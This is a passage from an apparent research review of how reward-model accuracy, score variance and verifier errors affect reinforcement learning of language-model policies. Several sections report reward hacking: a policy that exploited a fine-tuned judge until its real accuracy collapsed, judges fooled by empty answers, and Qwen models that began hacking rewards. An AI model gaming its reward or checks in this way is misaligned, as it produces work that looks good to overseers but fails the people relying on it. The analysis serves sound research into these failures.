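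| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% policy responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% policy responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% policy responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
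| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The five trained models rank in nearly opposite orders in the two accuracy columns. The model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses judges only 59% of the policy's own pairs correctly, not much better than guessing. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. This supports the overfitting explanation for the accuracy paradox, if that explanation is read charitably.

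They then trained the policy three times with each reward, for six epochs (passes through the prompts) each time. The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, as their theorems predict. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models did better than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and sometimes fell.

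After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward across the six reward models, not counting the original ArmoRM. Accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, and a measure that averaged variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But six models are very few for this kind of analysis. When Razin and colleagues compared only the rank order of the models, the correlation for variance fell to 0.71, which could easily arise by chance with six models.

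The negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule either, because it depends heavily on the squeezed model, which is perfectly accurate but was built to train policies slowly. Razin and colleagues say the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. Among the five trained models, accuracy on the policy's responses and reward variance both decrease down the table, so the results for those models can't show which of the two mattered. The squeezed model separates them, but developers wouldn't produce a model like it by accident.

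The training algorithm may also have made variance look more important than it would be with another algorithm. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't cancel out the scale of the scores. They say their conclusions also apply to GRPO, which is plausible when low variance comes from noisy scores that barely separate good responses from bad ones.

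A second experiment used four public reward models, with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench, to train several Pythia and Llama policies. No single reward model was best for every policy, and the most accurate one was not necessarily the most effective. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest gains in its own reward. Because it was inaccurate, those gains didn't carry over to the true reward. So high variance helps only when the reward model's scores roughly agree with the true reward.

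### Three reward models for open-ended questions

These experiments used policies that answered directly. Lv and colleagues compared reward models for a policy that reasons before answering, so their test is more relevant here, but they had no true reward to measure against.

The pointwise reward model trained on HelpSteer3 reached 85% accuracy on the validation data at its best. HelpSteer3's 40,500 questions cover many domains, and many follow on from an earlier conversation. Copies saved earlier in the same training run, at 75% and 65% accuracy, served as the less accurate reward models. All three therefore share an architecture and a data source, but the 65% model is only partly trained, so its mistakes may differ from those of a fully trained model with the same accuracy. For instance, a reward model fully trained on biased labels might be wrong just as often but much more confident.

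They trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 200 steps with each reward model, using nearly the same settings as in their mathematics experiments. They prompted the policy to think carefully about how to help, then summarise its reasoning and give the final response between answer tags. The reward model scored only the text between the tags, just as the checker in the mathematics experiments assessed only the final answer.

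After training, Lv and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the policies' answers on 200 validation questions. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, since language models often favour an answer because of its position. They report the net win rate, which is the share of questions one policy won minus the share it lost.

| Accuracy of the reward model | Wrong labels | Variance of its scores | Policy's net result against the 85% model's policy |
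|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 0.1937 | – |
| 75% | 25% | 0.1161 | −4% |
| 65% | 35% | 0.0672 | about −25% |

Three graduate students also compared the answers. They called fewer ties than GPT-4o but reached the same overall conclusions, with moderate to substantial agreement among themselves.

Lv and colleagues conclude that the 75% model trained the policy about as well as the 85% model. The data are compatible with this, but also with a real difference. A net win rate of 4% on 200 questions is a margin of eight questions. If there were no ties, the 95% confidence interval would run from 10 points behind to 18 points ahead. Ties would narrow it, but probably not enough to exclude zero. The 25-point gap is too large to result from the choice of questions alone. Chance variation in training could still explain part of it, since Lv and colleagues report no repeat runs.

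The table also doesn't show whether the 65% model improved the policy at all, because it compares the trained policies only with each other and not with the starting model. If even the 65% model brought a large improvement, the reward would only need to be roughly right, but if it made the policy worse, 65% accuracy would be too low for this task.

The same gap makes it hard to say how much reasoning contributed. The judges saw only the final answers, and Lv and colleagues did not train a policy to answer directly for comparison. A policy could have won by writing longer or better organised answers without thinking any better beforehand. The results show that a reward model's accuracy can affect the answers of a policy that reasons, but for the 7-billion-parameter model it is less clear whether it affects the reasoning itself.

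### Why the least accurate model did so much worse

Each step down in the table adds ten percentage points of errors, but the second step hurt performance far more. Lv and colleagues point out that comparing accuracies of 85% and 65% understates the difference, because the error rate more than doubles, from 15% to 35%. This explains why the 65% model did badly, but not why the 75% model did so well.

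Sampling noise could explain the pattern even if all the errors were random. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an answer written after long reasoning is better than a direct answer 60% of the time and worse 40% of the time. A perfect judge would then favour reasoning by a net 20 points. A reward model that ranks a share a of such pairs correctly, with random mistakes, favours it by only

net preference = 20 · (2a − 1) points

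| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Net preference for reasoning | Comparisons needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14 points | about 200 |
| 75% | 10 points | about 400 |
| 65% | 6 points | about 1,100 |

The last column shows how many comparisons it takes for the preference to reach twice its sampling error. Lowering accuracy from 85% to 75% adds about 200 comparisons, and lowering it from 75% to 65% adds about 700 more. A training run of fixed length could therefore be long enough for the 85% and 75% models but too short for the 65% model.

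A difficulty for this explanation is that the same policy lost only about four points on MATH-500 when 40% of its rewards were flipped. But on mathematics, better output raised its score enormously, so even a weakened signal was easy to detect. Two answers to an open-ended question often differ only slightly in quality, which makes a weakened signal harder to detect. The two results are also measured on different scales, so losing four points of accuracy and losing a quarter more comparisons than one wins could reflect similar differences in ability.

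The 65% model's errors may instead have been systematic. Early in training, a reward model may depend on simple features such as length or formatting, and a policy can learn to produce those. In a longer run, a policy that was only learning slowly because of random errors should catch up, but the gap should persist or grow if the policy was exploiting the reward model. Lv and colleagues evaluated their policies only at the end of training, because frequent evaluation by people or by GPT-4o was too expensive, so their experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

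Lv and colleagues suggest low variance as a further cause. The less accurate models' scores clustered around 0.5, even for responses they classified correctly. Accuracy and variance fell together, as they did in Razin and colleagues' five trained models, so this experiment can't separate their effects either. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is hard to train reward models to a chosen accuracy and variance at the same time.

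Some evidence still suggests that variance was the smaller problem. The 85% model's scores had 2.9 times the variance of the 65% model's, which by Razin and colleagues' formula makes the 65% model's lower limit on training time only about 1.4 times as high. This figure is rough because Lv and colleagues measured the variance across a validation set, not on the policy's own responses to each prompt. The mathematics settings also had no penalty for drift. If the same was true here, shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change which policy is best. And when Lv and colleagues corrected the 65% model's scores, its policy's deficit against the uncorrected 85% model's shrank from 25% to 8%, although the variance fell slightly.

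But variance can't be dismissed. A reward model's scores often cluster because it lacks information. In that case low variance and low accuracy have the same cause, and it may not be clear which one harmed the policy.

The accuracy figures are specific to this dataset. The policy was trained on HelpSteer3 questions, the same kind used to train the reward models, so the reward models may do worse on unfamiliar topics. Their accuracy was also measured on responses in the dataset, not on the policy's own. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model that ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly still worked well for training it. This is compatible with the poor result of Lv and colleagues' 65% model, because two responses from the same policy are often similar and therefore harder to rank. But a developer can't take 75% from Lv and colleagues' experiment as a safe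 minimum for other reward models.

### What the policy learns when only the answer is scored

Scoring only the answer prevents one kind of reward hacking, because the reasoning can then raise the reward only by changing the answer. If the reward model were also given the reasoning, the policy could increase its reward by making the reasoning sound careful or confident.

The reward, however, gives the policy little information about which parts of its reasoning helped. In a mathematics problem, one wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, which the checker marks down. On an open-ended question, the policy might plan for many paragraphs and then write much the same answer as it would have without planning. The reward model would score both answers about the same, so ordinary scoring noise could decide whether training encourages the planning.

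An accurate reward model reduces this problem only if it is accurate about the kind of improvement that reasoning brings. Suppose planning helps the policy follow a user's request for a summary of no more than 100 words. A reward model that counts the words will reward the planning. One that mostly scores tone and layout will give it almost no reward, even if its average accuracy is high because it matches human preferences on most other pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* gives some reason to worry about this, since precise instructions were one of the two areas where good calibration was the weakest evidence of accuracy.

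### Reward models that reason before they judge

A reward model that checks such details may itself need to reason. Generative reward models do this by writing out their reasons before choosing between two responses. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who worked mainly at Alibaba's Qwen group, asked whether the reasons matter or only the choice.

A model's rationale consistency is the average share of human experts' points that it recovers when it explains its own judgments. To create the checklists for this measure, GPT-5 split the comments that experts had written to explain their choices in HelpSteer3 into separate points. Then 19 language models judged the same pairs of responses and listed their reasons, and another language model matched these reasons one to one with the points on the checklists.

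In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 on their length. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the experts preferred. o3's reasons, which included that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, matched three of the four expert points. o3-mini's reasons were about emojis, labels and a statement in the response that it met the limit, and matched none of the expert points. Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points.

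Wang and colleagues call a right choice made for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals during training, and these results give no evidence of that. The practical concern is that a reward model choosing by emojis will agree with people as long as good responses happen to contain them, but a policy can learn to add emojis to bad ones.

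To see whether better reasons make a better reward model, the researchers trained two versions of the same Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. One version earned a reward only for choosing the response that people preferred. The other earned

reward = reward for the reasons × reward for the choice

The choice counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, so good reasons earn nothing when the choice is wrong. The reward for the reasons is higher when more of them match the human checklist and when the matching ones come first. Suppose the checklist has four points and the model gives three reasons, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. Rewarding the reasons alone led the model to make choices that contradicted them.

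Both versions earned almost the same reward for their choices during training. But the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% in the version trained only on choices, and fell to nearly zero in the version also trained on reasons. Checking details takes extra work, and the version trained only on choices got no extra reward for it.

The researchers then used each version as the reward model for the same policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a little instruction training. The table gives the two reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the policies' scores on the two parts of Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended prompts.

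| Training of the reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on hard prompts | Policy on creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 21.2% | 69.1% |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 12.6% on hard prompts and 41.1% on creative writing, so both reward models helped a great deal. The difference between them is clear on creative writing, but on hard prompts the confidence intervals overlap, so the two could be equally good.

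Wang and colleagues think creative writing gained more because its prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge overlooks. If they are right, the policy learned to meet requirements because the reward model had started to check them. A policy would need this kind of accuracy from its reward model to benefit from planning its answers. But the experiment compares only the quality of the responses, so it doesn't show whether the policy reasoned differently.

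The two reward models were equally accurate during training, but the one trained on reasons was 6.3 points more accurate on JudgeBench. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have picked the better reward model, so the comparison doesn't show that reasons matter beyond accuracy. The model trained on reasons also learned from expert checklists that the other never used, so some of its advantage may come from having more human information. The result is better evidence that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can still differ greatly, and that harder test data can reveal some of those differences.

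## Training against checkers and judges with natural errors

When researchers inject errors into a reward, they know how often it is wrong and in what way. For the answer checkers, unit tests and judging models that developers use, they have to find this out by comparing the verdicts with more reliable ones. Several teams have done this and also trained policies on the faulty verdicts. Some policies learned about as well as they would have with a better verifier, while others ended up worse than they started. The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of which would happen.

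### The errors that verifiers make

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They used GPT-4o's labels as ground truth, which closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the simplest checker rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. In one case, the checker rejected 45° when the answer key gave the same angle as π/4. On questions from physics, finance and other fields, the three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

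A checker's accuracy depends heavily on how a developer sets it up. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers. One accepted 53.8% of the answers and another accepted 95.2%.

Language models used as judges tend to err in the other direction. Gupta and Joshi report the following error rates, from which J can be calculated.

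| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The first two rows are for MATH-500. The reward model's figures come from a different test, in which researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones. Those wrong answers may be easier to spot than a policy's real mistakes. A reward model also gives a score instead of a verdict, so its error rates depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off would reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones.

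Unit tests usually err by accepting wrong solutions, because they are incomplete. But when language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests rejected a solution known to be correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a language model.

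Rule-based checkers do some harm when they reject correct answers. In one experiment in the same survey, a policy averaged 51.8% with the checker's natural mistakes and 54.5% when a second model repaired them. The damage may be limited because these mistakes cluster by question. If a checker rejects every correct answer to a question, all the responses earn zero, so the question gives GRPO no signal, correct or misleading. If the checker rejects only some ways of writing the answer, the policy can learn to use the others.

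### A judge that tested well and trained badly

One way to reduce a rule-based checker's false negatives, the correct answers it rejects, is to have a language model judge reconsider every rejection. Huang and colleagues built verifiers of this kind. The combined verifier accepts an answer if either part accepts it. The judge can therefore only add acceptances, which reduces false negatives when the added answers are correct and increases false positives when they are wrong.

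The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. A second version was fine-tuned on about 20,000 of the judge's own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. Among answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge recognised from 49% to 62%. The share of its acceptances that were correct also rose, from 68% to 73%.

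They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no penalty for drift, using different verifiers and three sets of questions. DeepscaleR and Skywork-OR1 contain mathematics problems, and their scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best point. WebInstruct covers general science, and its scores are from GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The table also includes general-verifier, a judge that another team fine-tuned.

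| Verifier | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule-based checker | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Checker and original judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Checker and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Checker and newly fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The newly fine-tuned judge was better than the original on the test but worse for training. To find out why, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o mark the policy's answers. On DeepscaleR, the fine-tuned judge's reward matched the reward from GPT-4o's marks until about iteration 450. Then the judge's reward rose sharply, and by the end of the run the GPT-4o reward had fallen steeply and accuracy had collapsed. The 55.6 in the table does not reflect the collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint. The two rewards diverged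 at step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and after about 200 steps on WebInstruct.

Some judging models can be led to approve empty or contentless answers, and once training has reinforced such answers, the policy stops reasoning.

The usual error rates showed almost no sign of a problem. On DeepscaleR, 98.6% of the answers accepted by the checker and original judge together were correct, and they accepted 96.8% of all correct answers. With the fine-tuned judge, the figures were 98.3% and 97.3%. If 60% of the tested answers were correct, the second pair of figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 2.5% and a J of 0.95. Random errors at that level would hardly slow learning.

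The fine-tuning data may explain part of the failure. It contained only verdicts on genuine attempts to solve problems, so the judge wasn't fine-tuned to reject answers that were not attempts at all. But fine-tuning doesn't always cause this failure, since policies trained with general-verifier did well on all three sets of questions.

Huang and colleagues put more weight on whether the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because an answer can influence that reasoning. They trained another policy with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict directly. The judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for the rule-based checker. Written reasoning could improve a judge's verdicts on ordinary responses and still give the policy more ways to exploit the judge. That could reconcile this result with Wang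 and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained policies better after it had learned to give good reasons, since they measured how well the reward model judged ordinary responses.

A successful training run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. The original judge also accepted many of the answers that Huang and colleagues designed to fool it, but the policy never exploited this, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough. Whether training collapses can also depend on the random seed. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, training on MATH against one judge collapsed with 5 of 10 seeds.

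### Training with more and less accurate judges

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for judges that are given a reference answer. They collected questions from 41 sources and answers from 22 models, and at least two people marked each answer. The standard set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. A harder set has 1,000 answers on which five strong judging models disagreed.

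Gupta and Joshi report that training against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while training against judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved it. These two figures match the scores of Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively, on the standard set. The turning point could lie anywhere between 81% and 92%.

Random errors can't easily explain why the weaker judges did harm. When half of the answers in a test set are correct, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. In theory, random errors at that level should slow learning rather than reverse it, and Lv and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy learned well at a J of only 0.2. The weaker judges either made errors that the policy could exploit or were much less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's.

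Accuracy was much lower on the harder set, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 51.5%. It made 485 errors, but the set contains only 291 correct answers, so it must have accepted at least 194 wrong answers. Its false-positive rate was therefore at least 27%. The accuracy of Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model from Meta, fell from 90% to 48.5%.

By contrast, the accuracy of Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, rose from 67% on the standard set to 76% on the harder one. That doesn't mean it is better at hard cases, because about 71% of the answers in the harder set are wrong, and a checker that rejected everything would score 71%. Math-Verify's results are also a reason not to apply the 81% figure to rule-based checkers. It scored well below 81% on the standard set, which includes many multiple-choice and text answers, but policies learn mathematics well from checkers of this kind.

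Plesner and colleagues compared two judges on Python exercises. A language model read each program and predicted which unit tests it would pass, instead of running the tests. The policy, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.487 before training.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

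With the 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's performance peaked at step 39 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. That looks like reward hacking, although Plesner and colleagues point out that they measured performance and reward on different exercises. The policy still finished well above its starting point, so training against a poor judge can improve a policy before it starts to make it worse.

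Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct programs, but a larger share of the programs that the smaller judge accepted were wrong. These false positives may have caused the decline, but the decline could also have caused part of the difference between the judges. Suppose a judge always accepts 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. If 80% of the policy's programs are correct, 95% of the accepted ones will be correct. If only 30% are correct, the figure drops to 67% although the judge hasn't changed. Testing both judges on the same programs would help separate the two explanations. There was also only one training run per judge.

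### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

False positives don't always lead to reward hacking. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained policies on 250 MBPP exercises, using either the original tests (about three per exercise) or a larger set that other researchers had generated (about 105 per exercise). Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

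The main policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. Zhang trained it five times with each set of tests, for 400 steps per run, and chose the main analysis in advance. The policies rewarded by the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the others. On 292 other exercises, scored with the larger test sets, they did only 0.20 points worse, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference was 0.75 points.

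The scoring should, if anything, favour the policies trained with the larger tests, so it probably doesn't hide a bigger loss. But training improved both kinds of policy by only about 2 points on these exercises. A loss of 0.75 points would be over a third of that gain, so the experiment can't rule out an effect that is large relative to the gain.

Zhang checked all 2,821 apparent false positives recorded for the Qwen model (cases in which a rewarded program failed the larger tests) and confirmed a real bug in 47.6% of them. The others mostly failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits. For two other small models, the shares with real bugs were 45% and 63%. Treating the larger test set as perfect would therefore overestimate the original tests' false positives by about a factor of two.

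The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests stayed about the same during training in the Qwen model. It didn't grow in the other two models either when Zhang trained them for 800 steps, although the evidence for one of them, a Llama model, is too weak to rule out a modest rise. The models had made the same kinds of mistake before training, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones.

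The way GRPO compares responses explains part of this. A correct program and a wrong one that both pass get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. But when every passing program in a group is wrong, training reinforces only wrong programs. For the Qwen model, every passing program failed the larger tests in about 12% of the groups that had at least one passing program.

The mistakes were also concentrated in particular exercises. On the 77 exercises that Zhang had flagged before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one exercise is usually useless for another. But in Egashira and colleagues' injected-error experiments, one word could earn a false reward on every problem. The habit can spread across a policy's responses only if the shortcut works on many problems.

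Training with the original tests might still do harm on the kinds of exercise where those tests are weak. On held-out exercises of this kind, the Qwen policies trained with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the others. But one of the other two models showed a 1.4-point difference in the opposite direction, so this could be chance. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find general weaknesses in a test set that these models could not.

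### Why accuracy measured before training can mislead

Developers usually test a verifier on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers the verifier has to judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how a judge's errors depend on the problem and on the model that answered it. They had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then had each model judge the answers without a reference answer.

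Judges were more likely to accept a correct answer when the problem was easy, and worse at detecting a wrong answer when it came from a strong model. Gupta and Joshi report from this study that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. They also report that the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model became stronger.

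If a judge kept accepting 90% of correct answers while its rejection of wrong ones fell like this, its J would drop from 0.58 to 0.07. As a policy improved, it could therefore lose most of its training signal even if it never exploited the judge. More training might not help, because each improvement could make the remaining mistakes harder to detect.

Errors on hard problems are especially relevant to reasoning because working through several steps helps mainly on those problems. A judge that rejects 49% of correct answers to hard problems has a J of at most 0.51 on them, while its J on the easiest quarter could be as high as 0.99. An average over both groups could make the judge look adequate even though it gives a weak reward for the responses in which reasoning helped most.

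The same may not happen during training. Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, and their judges had no reference answers. A reference should make a plausible mistake easier to detect. Still, Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers with references also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems whose answers can be written in many ways.

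Gupta and Joshi cite a training experiment in which a judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

A fixed test set can miss errors that are rare at first. If a certain kind of answer makes up 0.1% of a policy's responses, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained generated 8,192 responses per iteration, so it would produce about eight such answers each time. If the verifier wrongly accepted them, training could make them common. A larger test set collected before training would help only if it included enough of these answers to reveal the problem.

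Rewarding a model with a checker that is more accurate on a fixed test can also bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is a far more accurate classifier than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved a policy by only 0.8 points. Math-Verify may already have given correct rewards for most of the answers that mattered for training.

### Whether the kind of error matters more than the rate

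Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026 and concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors affects training more than their rate does. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to produce can stop progress or cause collapse. Errors that the policy can't exploit, such as those in Zhang's unit tests, have limited effects or reduce accuracy gradually.

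In Huang and colleagues' WebInstruct experiments, training worked much better with the checker that had more false negatives. The rule-based checker had rejected 53% of correct answers in the earlier test, but training against it still raised the policy's score by 5 points. Adding the fine-tuned judge should have reduced those rejections, but the policy ended up 0.5 points below its starting score.

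But the structure of errors can affect their rate. Once a policy starts to exploit an error, the error rate rises, so a measurement late in training would reveal a bad verifier. The conclusion applies mainly to error rates measured beforehand. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training.

The distinction between exploitable and other errors is more useful for explaining past results than for predicting new ones, because it can be hard to tell in advance which errors are exploitable. Egashira and colleagues could predict this in simple arithmetic because they had chosen the errors themselves. With a natural judge, researchers often discover an exploitable error only after a policy has exploited it. Zhang's tests count as safe because three small models did not exploit them in runs of 400 or 800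 steps, but a larger model or a longer run might.

The survey compares the direction of effects but not their size, because the studies used different models, training budgets and standards of correctness. Several of its main findings come from experiments with only one random seed or one combination of policy and judge. Few of the trained policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

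Of the 46 training studies, 44 used Qwen models, which is a particular problem for conclusions about exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers first trained models on examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two Qwen models then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted. If Qwen models find exploitable errors more easily than other models do, the literature overstates how often a faulty verifier leads to collapse. Qwen models also learn well from random noise that ruins some Llama models, so the literature may understate the harm from ordinary errors.

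## Small models: when correcting the reward model restored reasoning

Lv and colleagues had no correct answers to check against, so they adjusted the scores of their HelpSteer3 reward models indirectly, by adding a small share of the reasoning pattern reward to low ones. They report the most striking result for a policy with 3 billion parameters.

### How the correction works

The reward model reads only the final answer and gives it a score s. If s is 0.5 or more, the policy receives that score unchanged. If s is below 0.5, the policy receives

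corrected score = s + 0.1 · P

where P is the reasoning pattern reward for the thinking text alone. P rises by 0.025 for each of the 40 phrases that appears, minus the penalty for repetition, so the bonus can't exceed 0.1. Three made-up responses to one question, none of them repetitive, show the effect.

| Score for the answer | Phrases in the thinking | Bonus | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
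| 0.42 | 12 | 0.030 | 0.450 |
| 0.49 | 30 | 0.075 | 0.565 |
| 0.55 | 30 | none | 0.550 |

The response that started at 0.42 stays last. The one that started at 0.49 overtakes the one at 0.55, although its answer scored lower and its thinking contains no more of the phrases than the other's. The response at 0.55 would have received the bonus too if its answer had not scored above the threshold.

This creates a perverse incentive near the threshold, because a policy with 30 phrases in its thinking receives less reward if its answer's score improves from 0.49 to 0.55. Such reversals can happen only among scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The 85% reward model probably gives few scores in that range, since their variance of 0.1937 is close to 0.25, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1. The 65% model's scores cluster around 0.5, and if they followed a bell curve with the reported variance, about 30%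 would fall in that range. So the correction reorders responses most often under the least accurate reward model, whose original ranking was also the least reliable.

Lv and colleagues also considered lowering the high scores of responses that lack reasoning phrases, but decided against it because they saw no good way to choose the size of the reduction. Too large a reduction would make the phrases dominate the reward, and their policy had already learned to reason past the length limit when it was rewarded only for phrases.

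The bonus also goes to bad answers that the reward model was right to score low. Lv and colleagues accept this because they think bad answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. But it means the method doesn't detect false negatives. It assumes that a low-scoring response is more likely to be a false negative if its thinking contains more of the phrases.

The results also do not establish that the correction improves calibration in the statistical sense. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated, so that 42% of the responses it scores at 0.42 are good. The correction moves those with 12 phrases to 0.45. If the phrases are unrelated to quality, 42% of these responses are still good, and their calibration error has risen from zero to three percentage points. If responses with more phrases are better than their scores imply, the correction could reduce the error instead. Settling this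 would require comparing the corrected scores with human labels, but Lv and colleagues report neither accuracy nor calibration error after the correction.

### Results for the 7-billion-parameter policy

Lv and colleagues first tested the correction on Qwen-2.5-7B, using the same 200 questions and judges as in their comparison of uncorrected reward models. Without correction, the policy trained with the 65% model trailed the one trained with the 85% model by 25%. Correcting the 65% model's scores reduced that gap to 8%. Correcting the 85% model's scores also helped. In the best case, a policy trained on corrected scores had a net win rate of 30% over one trained on the original scores.

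The 30% margin is 60 questions out of 200, too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The 8% figure is less certain. If there were no ties, its 95% confidence interval would run from 22 points behind to 6 points ahead, so the corrected 65% model may have worked as well as the original 85% model or clearly worse. Each policy also seems to come from only one training run.

The judges saw only the final answers, while the bonus depended only on the thinking. So rewarding phrases in the thinking led to answers that the judges preferred. In one printed example, the question was how to build a chatbot. The policy trained with the original 85% reward model wrote a program with a single test case. The policy trained with the corrected reward model wrote more detailed code and comments, with a fuller main function and a conversation loop.

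A fuller answer could come from better thinking or from a general habit of writing more. Under the judging instructions, more information and better coverage of the user's needs counted in an answer's favour, and Lv and colleagues report no comparison between answers of equal length. They also didn't try a different bonus, such as one for the length of the thinking or one given at random, so it is hard to say whether the phrases mattered or whether any bonus for low-scoring responses would have helped.

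The variance of the scores fell slightly after the correction, to 0.1889 for the 85% model and 0.0653 for the 65% model. Lv and colleagues conclude that higher variance can't explain the improvement. This is true of the variance they measured, which covers a whole validation set and tends to fall when the lowest scores move closer to the rest. But learning depends on the variance among responses to the same prompt, which could have risen. For example, if four answers all scored 0.12 and had 4, 8, 16 and 24 phrases in their thinking, the correction would raise their scores to 0.13, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, giving the policy differences to learn from where there had been none.

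### What happened to the 3-billion-parameter policy

Lv and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-3B on HelpSteer3. With the original reward models, its responses first grew longer and then shrank rapidly to just a few tokens. They describe this as a training collapse and a failure to develop strong reasoning. They add that the developers of TinyZero, an open-source project on training models to reason, saw the same pattern when they trained a model on tasks beyond its initial abilities. They say the cause is still poorly understood.

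This policy had almost stopped responding, whereas one that had only stopped reasoning would still write answers. Many HelpSteer3 requests need long answers, and a response of a few tokens has no room for either reasoning or a useful answer. Lv and colleagues report no win rate for the policy, so they show that length collapsed but not that quality did. Still, it is hard to see how answers that short could have been helpful.

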